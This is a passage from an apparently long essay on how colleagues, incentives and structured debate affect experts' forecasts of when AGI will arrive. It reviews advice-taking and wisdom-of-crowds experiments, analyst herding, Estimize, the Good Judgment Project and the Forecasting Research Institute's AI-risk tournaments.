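People who know more about a question give advice less weight. In a second experiment, Yaniv gave 48 participants advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own answers. The half whose first answers were more accurate gave it weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, so they trusted distant advice least. The other half gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49. The better-informed half still probably moved more years in response to distant advice, since 0.17 of 94 years is about 16 years and 0.33 of 24 is about 8. An expert might therefore give little weight to the forecast of a colleague with a very short timeline and still change her own more than she would for a colleague who nearly agreed with her.

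Yaniv's third experiment shows that people also move their estimates towards advice that contains no information. The computer generated advice for 76 participants by adding years to their own answers or subtracting years from them, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Participants gave the advice average weights between 0.23 and 0.38, much like those in the first experiment, and their accuracy barely changed. They gave more weight to advice that pointed the right way, so they weren't following it blindly. Still, if Nadia moves her forecast a third of the way towards a colleague's date, that alone is poor evidence that the colleague knew something.

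Nadia has many colleagues, though, and people are bad at taking into account how many opinions they are given. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) showed participants two, four or eight opinions, and the participants heavily discounted those far from their own. According to Yaniv's (2012) summary of that work, people give the other opinions about the same total weight however many there are. They do seem to know that the number of opinions matters, because participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones.

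Giving eight advisers the same total weight as two is a large mistake if they are independent strangers, but a small one if they are colleagues who all read the same reports. If the advisers are as competent as you and all the errors are independent, two advisers deserve a total weight of 0.67 and eight deserve 0.89. If the advisers' errors correlate with one another at 0.5, but not with yours, the right weights are 0.57 and 0.64.

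### When a whole group exchanges estimates

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran twelve sessions with twelve students each at a university in Zurich. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and gave five successive answers to each. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing about other people's answers for the remaining two. They sat in separate cubicles, could not talk to each other, and earned money only for accuracy.

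When the students saw other people's answers, the spread of their own answers shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true value, which had been near the middle of the group's answers, also ended up closer to the edge. The students still became more confident than they did on questions they answered without any information about the others.

This experiment is a standard warning about listening to other people, but the warning concerns the group's average. Individual students probably gained. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of estimates if all errors are squared:

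average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates

Spread here means variance. If the spread of the forecasts shrinks while the error of their average stays the same, the average squared error of the individual forecasts has to fall. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2, 6 and 10 years, and the right answer is 10. After they talk, their forecasts move to 5, 6 and 7, leaving the average at 6.

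| | Forecasts (years) | Error of the average | Spread | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 2, 6, 10 | 16 | 10.7 | 26.7 |
| After talking | 5, 6, 7 | 16 | 0.7 | 16.7 |

The forecasters are now more accurate on average, so some extra confidence may be justified. But the one who had been right is now wrong, so a policymaker who consulted all three would no longer hear the correct date. The same conversations can make an expert's own timeline more accurate while making the range of timelines in her field less informative.

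Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, set out to explain why Lorenz and colleagues had found so little benefit. They gave 16 factual questions to undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, with 92 to 96 people in each of three conditions. In one condition, people answered each question twice, alone. In the other two, groups of 8 to 10 saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, typed messages for 90 seconds and then answered again privately. People in these groups became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or for the group's. People who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question.

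Gürçay and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear reasons as well as numbers. That may be part of the explanation, but they also scored each person's answer, while Lorenz and colleagues scored the group's average. The identity above shows that individuals can improve when the average doesn't, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

Most of the gain in accuracy may come from the first exchange of estimates. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an online game in which participants in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after participants first saw one another's guesses, and then only to 9.8.

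### When the group's average improves

The group's average can also improve, depending partly on who listens to whom. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network (where everyone has similar influence), a centralised network (where one person has much more than the rest) or a control condition. They compared participants' answers before and after social influence. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, and exchange improved group estimates in decentralised networks but worsened them in centralised ones.

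If everyone has equal influence and is equally willing to move, exchanging estimates doesn't change the group's average. The average improves if people who are closer to the truth move less, as Yaniv's better-informed participants did. Suppose the right answer is 10 years, a well-informed forecaster says 10, and a less informed one says 2. In Yaniv's first experiment, people who knew more gave other people's estimates a weight of 0.20, and people who knew less gave them 0.33. With those weights, the two forecasts become 8.4 and 4.6, and their average rises from 6.0 to 6.5.

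In a centralised network everyone moves towards the same person, as Ben and Chloe moved towards Ana in the DeGroot example. If the group's average is 6 years and the right answer is 10, a central forecaster who says 4 will move the average further from 10, while one who says 12 will move it closer.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four sets of experimental data from 2,885 people. They concluded that the benefit of social influence depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how the first estimates are distributed, so neither alone is enough to predict the result.

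The Zurich experiment shows why the distribution of estimates matters. Students estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. Their median first estimate was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. If a student who had said 130 gave that mean a weight of 0.02, she would move to 180, very close to the true figure, but a weight of 0.27 would move her to 809. Lorenz and colleagues note that the slight improvement they saw came partly from such inflated means, which pulled low answers up towards the truth. Timelines are similarly lopsided, so colleagues who report their group's mean will influence a listener differently from colleagues who report its median. The amount of detail people see probably matters less. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found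 comparable gains in accuracy whether people saw all the estimates or only an average.

Sharing estimates works worst when most people start out wrong in the same direction. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people then move towards the common answer, and the group agrees more strongly on a value that may be far from the truth. An AI laboratory that attracts people with short timelines, or a university department full of sceptics, could start in this position if the view most of its members hold is wrong.

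### Whether people discount repeated information

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people avoid double counting when they know exactly where their information comes from. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, had to estimate an unknown number from computers' reports. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three. The instructions explained this arrangement in detail, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

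In one task the four estimates were 12 (from A), 9, 10 and 0, so participants who saw averages received 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates. For example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, that number must be 9. The original estimates have a mean of 7.75, but the reported numbers have a mean of 9.88 because A's estimate is included in all of them. The median answer was 8 among participants who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the averages.

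Across 188 participants, answers differed significantly in the direction that double counting predicts in nine of ten tasks. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias. Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0 (removes all the repetition) to 1 (removes none). In the main experiment, the median score was 0.68 for participants who saw the averages and 0.05 for the rest. Someone with a score of 0.68 gives computer A about half of the total weight, when the correct weight is a quarter. Most people scored near 0 or 1, and those with better school grades and reasoning scores tended to double count less.

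Participants could do the arithmetic, but they mainly failed to notice the repetition or to see what to do about it. When Enke and Zimmermann reduced the task to two computers and one average, the bias disappeared. It returned when they added more reports based on the same two computers, although the necessary calculation was no harder. It shrank when participants alternated between tasks with separate estimates and tasks with averages, which drew their attention to the difference.

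Enke and Zimmermann came closer to real forecasting when they showed people newspaper reports of economic growth forecasts. A German institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, and readers again appeared to count its view twice. In a separate experiment, people traded on information with this kind of overlap and learned little, even though they saw the right answer after every round.

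Nadia's task is harder than these participants' because she has no diagram of who told whom and hears far more than four reports. But double counting doesn't always make a forecast worse. In the example above, the true number was 10, so the people who double counted happened to come closer.

Repetition can also make people too confident. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict, yet trust agreement among opinions that aren't independent. As a result, they can feel more confident in their less accurate judgements. By this argument, Nadia might be more confident after hearing five colleagues repeat 2029 than after hearing five give dates from 2029 to 2060, even if the varied group gives her much more information.

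### Public agreement and private belief

Participants in most of these experiments answered privately, often for money, and had little reason to please anyone, so the changes in their estimates mainly show informational influence. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied a situation with much more social pressure. He asked groups of male college students to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. All but one of the students in each group worked for Asch, and on most trials they unanimously chose an obviously wrong line. The real participants gave the same wrong answer on about a third of those trials, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the real participants never went along with the group.

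When Asch let a real participant write down his answers while the others spoke aloud, he went along with their wrong answers much less often, which means that many of the spoken errors were public compliance. When one other person gave the right answers, errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. This suggests that Nadia would find it much easier to say "2045" at lunch if one colleague regularly said "2050".

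A participant who gave Asch a wrong answer usually knew privately that it was wrong, because he could see which lines matched. But nobody can see when AGI will arrive, so Nadia can more easily come to believe the forecast she gives.

Discussion can also change private views. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students to privately rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans. The students then discussed the statements in small groups, agreed on group ratings, and privately rated the statements again. They had started out mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans. The group ratings were stronger in both directions, and the students' private ratings stayed stronger afterwards.

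Discussion can move a group's average further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. Averaging alone can't produce this shift, because an average always lies between the opinions that go into it. If the same thing happens with timelines, discussion could move a group's typical median from 2031 to 2029 with no new evidence, perhaps because its members heard a one-sided set of arguments. The analogy is loose, however, because attitudes to a president have no correct value, and the discussions that Gürçay and colleagues arranged brought most answers closer to the truth.

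### What changes outside the laboratory

AI experts differ from the students in these experiments and hear their colleagues' forecasts under different conditions, and some of these differences should make colleagues less influential. An AI researcher has thought about her forecast more than a student has thought about the Suez Canal, and Yaniv's results suggest that she will give advice less weight. She may also have good reasons for caution. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice may look like an error in an experiment but still make sense in ordinary life, where people who trust too easily can suffer badly.

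Uncertainty has the opposite effect. Nobody knows the date of AGI the way a historian knows when a canal opened, so even an expert may behave like Yaniv's less informed participants, who gave distant advice a weight of about 0.5. A newcomer without a settled timeline is especially likely to do so.

Late feedback makes it harder to decide whom to trust. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form opinions of their advisers and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If a colleague predicts AGI by 2029, that forecast can't be proved wrong until 2029 has passed, though failed predictions about next year's systems could damage her reputation sooner. In the meantime, people may judge her by her confidence or her job. The delay probably lets poor forecasters keep their influence for longer, and good forecasters may have to wait just as long for the influence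 they deserve.

Friends should have more influence than strangers. Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own estimates but not for an adviser's. Nadia's colleagues tell her their reasons over lunch, which removes much of that difference and gives her more to learn from. She also cares what they think of her, so normative influence may add to the effect. But friends are less useful as a check. The student advisers who reduced errors by a fifth were a random sample, and their mistakes probably overlapped less than those of close colleagues do.

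Years of contact probably make the largest difference to how far an expert moves. Nadia's forecast starts at 2045, and her colleagues' typical median is 2029. If she gives their view a weight of 0.27 once, she moves to about 2041. If she does this in each of five conversations, always starting from her latest forecast, she reaches 2032. That is probably too fast, because a date she already knows should surprise her less each time. But even slower movement would take her much further than one laboratory session could.

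More contact won't improve an expert's accuracy at the same rate, because repeated conversations help only if her colleagues keep bringing her new arguments or results. Over several years among colleagues, her timeline will therefore probably move further than the laboratory results suggest, but each year of movement will probably improve its accuracy less. Her colleagues' access to unreleased models could partly make up for the smaller gain in accuracy, because a student guessing the date of the Suez Canal had no adviser with comparable inside information.

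## Field evidence from analysts and forecasting tournaments

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings every quarter, read one another's forecasts and soon find out who was right. Volunteers in forecasting tournaments do much the same for elections and wars. Unlike the students in laboratory experiments, analysts have careers to protect, so they may publish forecasts they don't quite believe. Research on both groups applies to AI timelines only by analogy.

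### Why agreeing can pay

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) turned this idea into a theory of reputational herding. In its model, managers sometimes copy one another's investment decisions and ignore substantial private information. Society loses that information, but copying can be rational for a manager who cares how employers judge her ability.

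The theory assumes that able people tend to see the same thing, while less able people make unrelated mistakes. Suppose half of all analysts are able. The able ones all notice the same evidence about whether a company's profits will rise, and it points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The others just guess. An employer hears two analysts' answers, takes both at face value and later learns what happened. The employer should then put these probabilities on one of the analysts being able:

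| | Her colleague agreed | Her colleague disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| She was right | 64% | 47% |
| She was wrong | 53% | 20% |

The employer initially put the chance that the analyst is able at 50 per cent. That estimate falls slightly if she is right alone and rises slightly if she is wrong along with others. If she were able and right, an able colleague would have agreed with her, so a lone correct answer looks more like luck. An analyst who speaks second therefore has a reason to repeat the first answer even when her own evidence contradicts it. She may do so while believing that the others are wrong, whereas in an information cascade she would copy them because she thought they knew more.

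*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which experts with strong reputations herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and can better survive a mistake. Experts in the model herd more when their information is highly correlated. If the model applies to AI, junior researchers who all read the same reports would be especially likely to herd.

### Why exaggerating can pay

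Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare forecasters who want to look well informed with forecasters who want to win a contest. Suppose public information suggests a company's profits will grow by 2 per cent, and an analyst's own, equally reliable research suggests 6 per cent. Her honest forecast is the midpoint, 4 per cent.

If her audience expects honesty and will judge her ability from her forecast and the outcome, their formula gives a forecast of 3 per cent. She looks able if her research seems to have pointed close to the outcome. Her best guess of the outcome is 4 per cent, so she pretends that her research pointed to 4 and forecasts 3, the midpoint of 2 and 4.

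If she is competing against many others for a single accuracy prize, the formula gives about 4.5 per cent. Moving slightly away from her best guess barely lowers her chance of being right. But it takes her further from the many forecasts near 2 per cent, so if she is right, she has fewer rivals for the prize.

Shading a forecast to look skilled stops working once the audience expects it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become less precise, but not biased in either direction. For example, a forecaster might reveal only whether her estimate is above or below the public expectation.

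Similar forecasts don't prove herding, because honest analysts who share public information will also make similar forecasts. A better test compares forecasts with outcomes. If analysts herd, those who forecast above the consensus have held back, so outcomes should on average be even higher than they forecast. If analysts exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus, outcomes should on average fall below those forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that recent tests on stock analysts point clearly to exaggeration. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, likewise found that analysts on average overweight their private information.

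Overconfident analysts would produce the same pattern, so the tests can't show whether analysts are trying to stand out. The tests can also overstate the evidence for a bias, because a single surprise makes many analysts wrong in the same direction. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that working forecasters simply copy one another.

### Careers and boldness

Averages can hide differences between inexperienced and experienced analysts. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, at the same level of accuracy, after bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early and revised more often, as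 one would expect given the greater risk to their jobs.

Marcelino's later thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), gives some idea of the size of such effects, using forecasts of American companies' earnings from 1983 to 2013. She measured boldness by how far an analyst's forecast was from the other analysts' average for the same company, then ranked the analysts and averaged each one's scores over three years. In an average year 10.6 per cent of analysts left the database. Those in the bottom 5 per cent for accuracy were 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than the rest.

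When Marcelino controlled for accuracy and experience, bolder analysts were also more likely to leave. She describes her effects as smaller than those in earlier work, and they weakened after 2003, when American regulators tightened the rules for analysts. She had to treat leaving the database as losing a job, although some analysts may have moved to firms it doesn't cover.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than forecasts that herded, and that analysts with more experience and better records were more likely to make them. People with better information have more reason to disagree with the consensus, so a junior analyst would not necessarily become more accurate by being bolder. But if juniors with good information hold back, their readers don't get that information.

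Employers can also reward forecasts that lean in a particular direction. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate analysts tended to move to better jobs, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus also tended to do so. When analysts covered shares that their employer had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less for their careers and optimism mattered more. An AI company that raises money by promising AGI soon could have a similar interest in short timelines, though nobody has tested whether this affects its employees' careers.

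Analysts compete for rankings as well as job security. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied data from 1991 to 2007 and found that analysts who were behind partway through a ranking period were more likely than those ahead to make their forecasts bolder. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts. A junior analyst may therefore stay close to the consensus to keep her job, but take more risks once she has fallen behind in the rankings.

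### The Estimize experiment

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used the site's record of what people had seen before they forecast. About a third of the users in the study were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in technology. Users earned points for being more accurate than Wall Street's consensus, and earned many more for bold forecasts that turned out right.

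On Estimize, users could open a page before forecasting that showed the company's past earnings, every other user's forecast and the average of those forecasts. The site logged who viewed the page and for how long. Da and Huang examined 2,147 earnings announcements from March 2012 to March 2015, each with at least ten forecasts. Users who had viewed the page for more than five seconds gave their own information less weight, and their errors were about 0.7 cents a share smaller.

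Da and Huang compared the average forecast of users who had looked with that of users who had not. The average from users who had not looked was more accurate for 59 per cent of announcements, even though those who had looked were individually more accurate for 54 per cent.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because users chose whether to look at others' forecasts, and they may have looked more often when a company was hard to forecast. The expected error of the group's average was 3.8 cents higher if everyone looked than if nobody did, a difference larger than the typical error of 3 cents. But when Da and Huang measured that error relative to Wall Street's error for the same company, the difference was only about 0.8 cents.

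Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, they hid other users' forecasts and their average from randomly chosen users. These "blind" users could still see Wall Street's consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by a user who could see everything, and analysed the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs.

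Users who could see the other forecasts were again slightly more accurate individually, by about 0.2 cents, and their forecasts were about 11 per cent less spread out. But the average forecast of users who couldn't see the others was closer to the truth for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.01 per cent of getting this result by chance. The chance of getting at least 62 heads in 103 tosses of a fair coin is about 2 per cent, so their evidence is weaker than their figure suggests.

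In a pilot with 13 companies, each user made a blind forecast and could then see the other forecasts and revise their own. For ten companies, individual forecasts were more accurate after revision. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

In the pilot, hiding the forecasts made the average more accurate in ten cases and less accurate in two, but it did not reduce the total error. Most of the ten improvements were tiny, and together they reduced the error by 3.2 cents a share. The other two cases increased it by the same amount, almost entirely because of the drug company Gilead.

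Estimize found the results convincing and, from November 2015, required every user to forecast before seeing anyone else's number. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's 57 per cent of the time before the experiments and 64 per cent of the time in the year after the switch. The gain was smaller, and not statistically significant, for companies with more than 30 forecasts. Other changes over those years may also have contributed.

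Da and Huang ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, counting views by highly ranked users more heavily. People who viewed a page gave their own information even less weight if the page included forecasts from highly ranked users. A user's rank was unrelated to their average accuracy.

### How looking helps one person and harms the average

Suppose a company will report earnings of 50 cents a share. Five users do their own research and estimate 47, 57, 42, 58 and 46. Their errors average 6 cents but cancel out, so the group's average is 50. Now suppose the first user posts 47, and each of the others forecasts the midpoint between 47 and their own estimate. The forecasts become 47, 52, 44.5, 52.5 and 46.5. The average individual error falls to 3.3 cents, but the group's average is now 48.5, 1.5 cents too low.

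The first user's 3-cent error used to count for a fifth of the group's average, but now the other four forecasts contain part of it too. The other users' own errors, which used to cancel it out, now count for only half as much. In the Zurich experiment, seeing other people's estimates made the estimates more similar without making their average significantly more accurate, and on Estimize the average usually became less accurate.

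A policymaker who averages the forecasts of an AI laboratory's employees would therefore prefer the ones they held before they talked.

### Teams that improved their forecasts

The Good Judgment Project found that discussion can help the group as well as the individual. Psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the project, which entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date.

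In the first year of the tournament described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to join small online teams. Team members were the most accurate. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals and beat the plain average of the crowd by about 10 per cent.

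Estimize users mostly saw numbers, while team members could share articles, explain their reasoning and find mistakes in one another's arguments. The project also had many separate teams. An early error could spread through one team without reaching the others, so averaging across teams could still cancel it out.

Several other features may have helped:

- **Scoring.** The project scored every forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. In the simplest version of this score, someone who says 80 per cent gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better.
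- **Feedback.** Most questions resolved within a year, so people could learn whose judgement to trust.
- **Training.** Some volunteers took a short course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened.
- **Norms of dissent.** Teams received advice on questioning one another's reasoning and avoiding groupthink.

The experiment can separate only some of these effects. Mellers and colleagues assigned training separately from teamwork, and each improved accuracy, so training doesn't explain the whole advantage of teams. But everyone received scores and feedback, so the comparison can't show whether teams would also have been more accurate without them. The advice on dissent came with team membership, so its effect can't be separated from that of discussion.

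The project then put the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters, the superforecasters, into separate teams, and they became even more accurate. It chose them for their past accuracy, regardless of their views on any particular question. An AI laboratory hires people for other reasons, and they may already agree about timelines when they join.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Metaculus hides the community's forecast for a while after a question opens, to keep the first few forecasts from anchoring later ones and gaining too much influence. No published study seems to have measured how this delay affects accuracy. Metaculus could measure this by varying the delay at random across questions, but for now the Estimize experiment is the closest evidence.

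Delaying the display of the community forecast has little effect on long-running questions. Metaculus's main question about the arrival of AGI has been open for years, so people who join it now can see the community's date before they choose their own. Prediction markets can't use such a delay because traders need to see the market price, which is the crowd's forecast.

### How AI timelines differ

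| | Stock analysts | Good Judgment Project | AI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | Weeks or months | Usually under a year | Years or decades |
| Scoring | Rankings and employers' records | One formula for every forecast | None yet for AGI, some for short-range predictions |
| Pay | Jobs depend partly on accuracy | A small reward for taking part | Usually unrelated to the forecast's accuracy |
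| Cost of being wrong alone | Possibly a job, especially early in a career | A poor score | Colleagues' doubts, long before the outcome |

The long wait probably strengthens reputational herding. In the example of the two analysts, the employer eventually learns who was right. Until then, the employer should think an analyst has a 60 per cent chance of being able if her colleague agrees with her, and a 33 per cent chance if he doesn't. People who forecast AGI may be judged for decades before anyone knows who was right. A junior researcher who forecasts AGI in 2060, in a laboratory where most people say 2029, can lose her colleagues' respect immediately, and if she is right, she won't get full credit until 2060.

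A forecaster's incentives also depend on her audience. If Nadia says 2031, she fits in at the laboratory but stands out at her old university. Public forecasters may compete to be remembered as the person who called the date, which rewards unusually early or late forecasts. Stock analysts seem to exaggerate their differences from the consensus more than they herd, so some pressures on an AI expert may push her away from her colleagues' date.

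AI experts have little financial reason to resist either pressure, because their salaries rarely depend on whether their timelines are right. A stock analyst, by contrast, may lose her job for copying a bad forecast.

AI experts can still get some of the feedback that tournament teams had by scoring predictions about next year's systems. Those scores would show who understands near-term progress, though not necessarily who is right about AGI. Laboratory employees who argue about forecasts for 2029 but never score any predictions have the kind of discussion that helped the Good Judgment teams, but lack the scores those teams used to decide whose arguments to trust.

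## Organised debates between AI forecasters who disagree

Philip Tetlock, who had helped lead the Good Judgment Project, and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive debate in 2023, in which superforecasters and AI experts were given reasons to try to change one another's minds. These studies are the closest thing to an experiment on how the people around AI forecasters affect their views, but the participants met opponents rather than colleagues. They also argued mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the results are only partly relevant to timelines.

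### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats from nuclear weapons, disease, climate change and AI. Phil Tetlock's research team invited volunteers with an online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which explained that they would compete on both accuracy and how persuasive their reasons were. Of the 169 forecasters, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reverses these two figures. But the tournament's full report lists 80 experts, with 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

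The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the later stages, the two groups argued with each other, and everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. Participants scored well if those predictions were close, which gave them a reason to understand opponents they thought were wrong. The organisers also awarded prizes for good written reasons.

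The two sides still ended far apart on risk. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

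### What happened to the timelines

The tournament also included two questions about timelines. One asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (convincing a judge who is trying to catch it out that it is human), answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game from 100 hours of play or less. The other asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives these medians for the final forecasts:

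| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the advanced system | 2060 | 2046 |
| 90 per cent range for that date | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

After months of discussion, the superforecasters' and AI experts' median dates were still 14 years apart. But the typical AI expert expected the advanced system 24 years after the tournament, so the superforecasters weren't arguing with people whose timelines were as short as those of Nadia's colleagues.

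The final dates don't show how far either group moved, but Hadshar reports how the spread within each group changed. During the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' median estimates fell by 38 per cent for the date of the advanced system and by 42 per cent for the Bostrom question. The students in Zurich converged similarly when they saw one another's answers. Discussion may therefore have brought superforecasters' timelines closer together but left them far from the experts' dates.

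AI experts' forecasts spread out instead. The standard deviation rose by 35 per cent for the advanced system and roughly trebled on the Bostrom question. However, only nine AI experts gave a date for the system and only five answered the Bostrom question, so one person could have caused most of the change. For example, if five experts gave 40, 43, 46, 49 and 52 per cent for AGI by 2050 and the last one then switched to 76, the standard deviation would treble while the median stayed at 46.

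About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, which could also have changed the spread. The experts were an unusual sample to begin with, since 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters.

Superforecasters' timelines depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey after the tournament, 26 per cent of them gave at least an even chance of AGI by 2070, but 38 per cent agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, which is nearly the same deadline. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13 per cent when the survey defined AGI as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. It is a little surprising that months of argument did not shift such loosely held forecasts more.

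### The 2023 debate

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

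The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. They had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in the 2022 tournament, and their reasons had impressed the organisers or other participants. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The researchers first sought recommendations for this group from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and expected its members to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent.

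For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and met on video calls, with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

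| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group's mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts. Six of them did so, and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had mistyped the original number. The sceptics' median moved slightly towards the other group, but their mean moved away.

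We can compare these changes with the laboratory results by treating each group's median as one person's estimate and the other group's starting median as advice. The weight of advice is then 0.20 for the concerned group and about 0.001 for the sceptics. But almost any change among the sceptics looks tiny in percentage points, because doubling a risk of 0.1 per cent adds only a tenth of a point. On a log-odds scale, which measures proportional changes in the odds, the weights are 0.05 for the concerned group and 0.03 for the sceptics. The average weight in Yaniv's first experiment was 0.27.

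Even these low weights may exaggerate how far opponents persuaded anyone, because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response as their reason, including one who went from 60 per cent to 30. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

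The study had no control group that forecast at the same times without debating, so the effect of the debate can't be separated from the effect of news. The concerned group's median ended at 20 per cent. The news alone might have lowered it to that level, in which case the debate had no net effect, or the release of GPT-4 alone might have raised it to 28, in which case the debate lowered it by 8 points. The tournament had no such control group either. The later debate had only 11 people on each side, so one or two changes of mind could have shifted a median noticeably.

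### How a question can close 5 per cent of a gap

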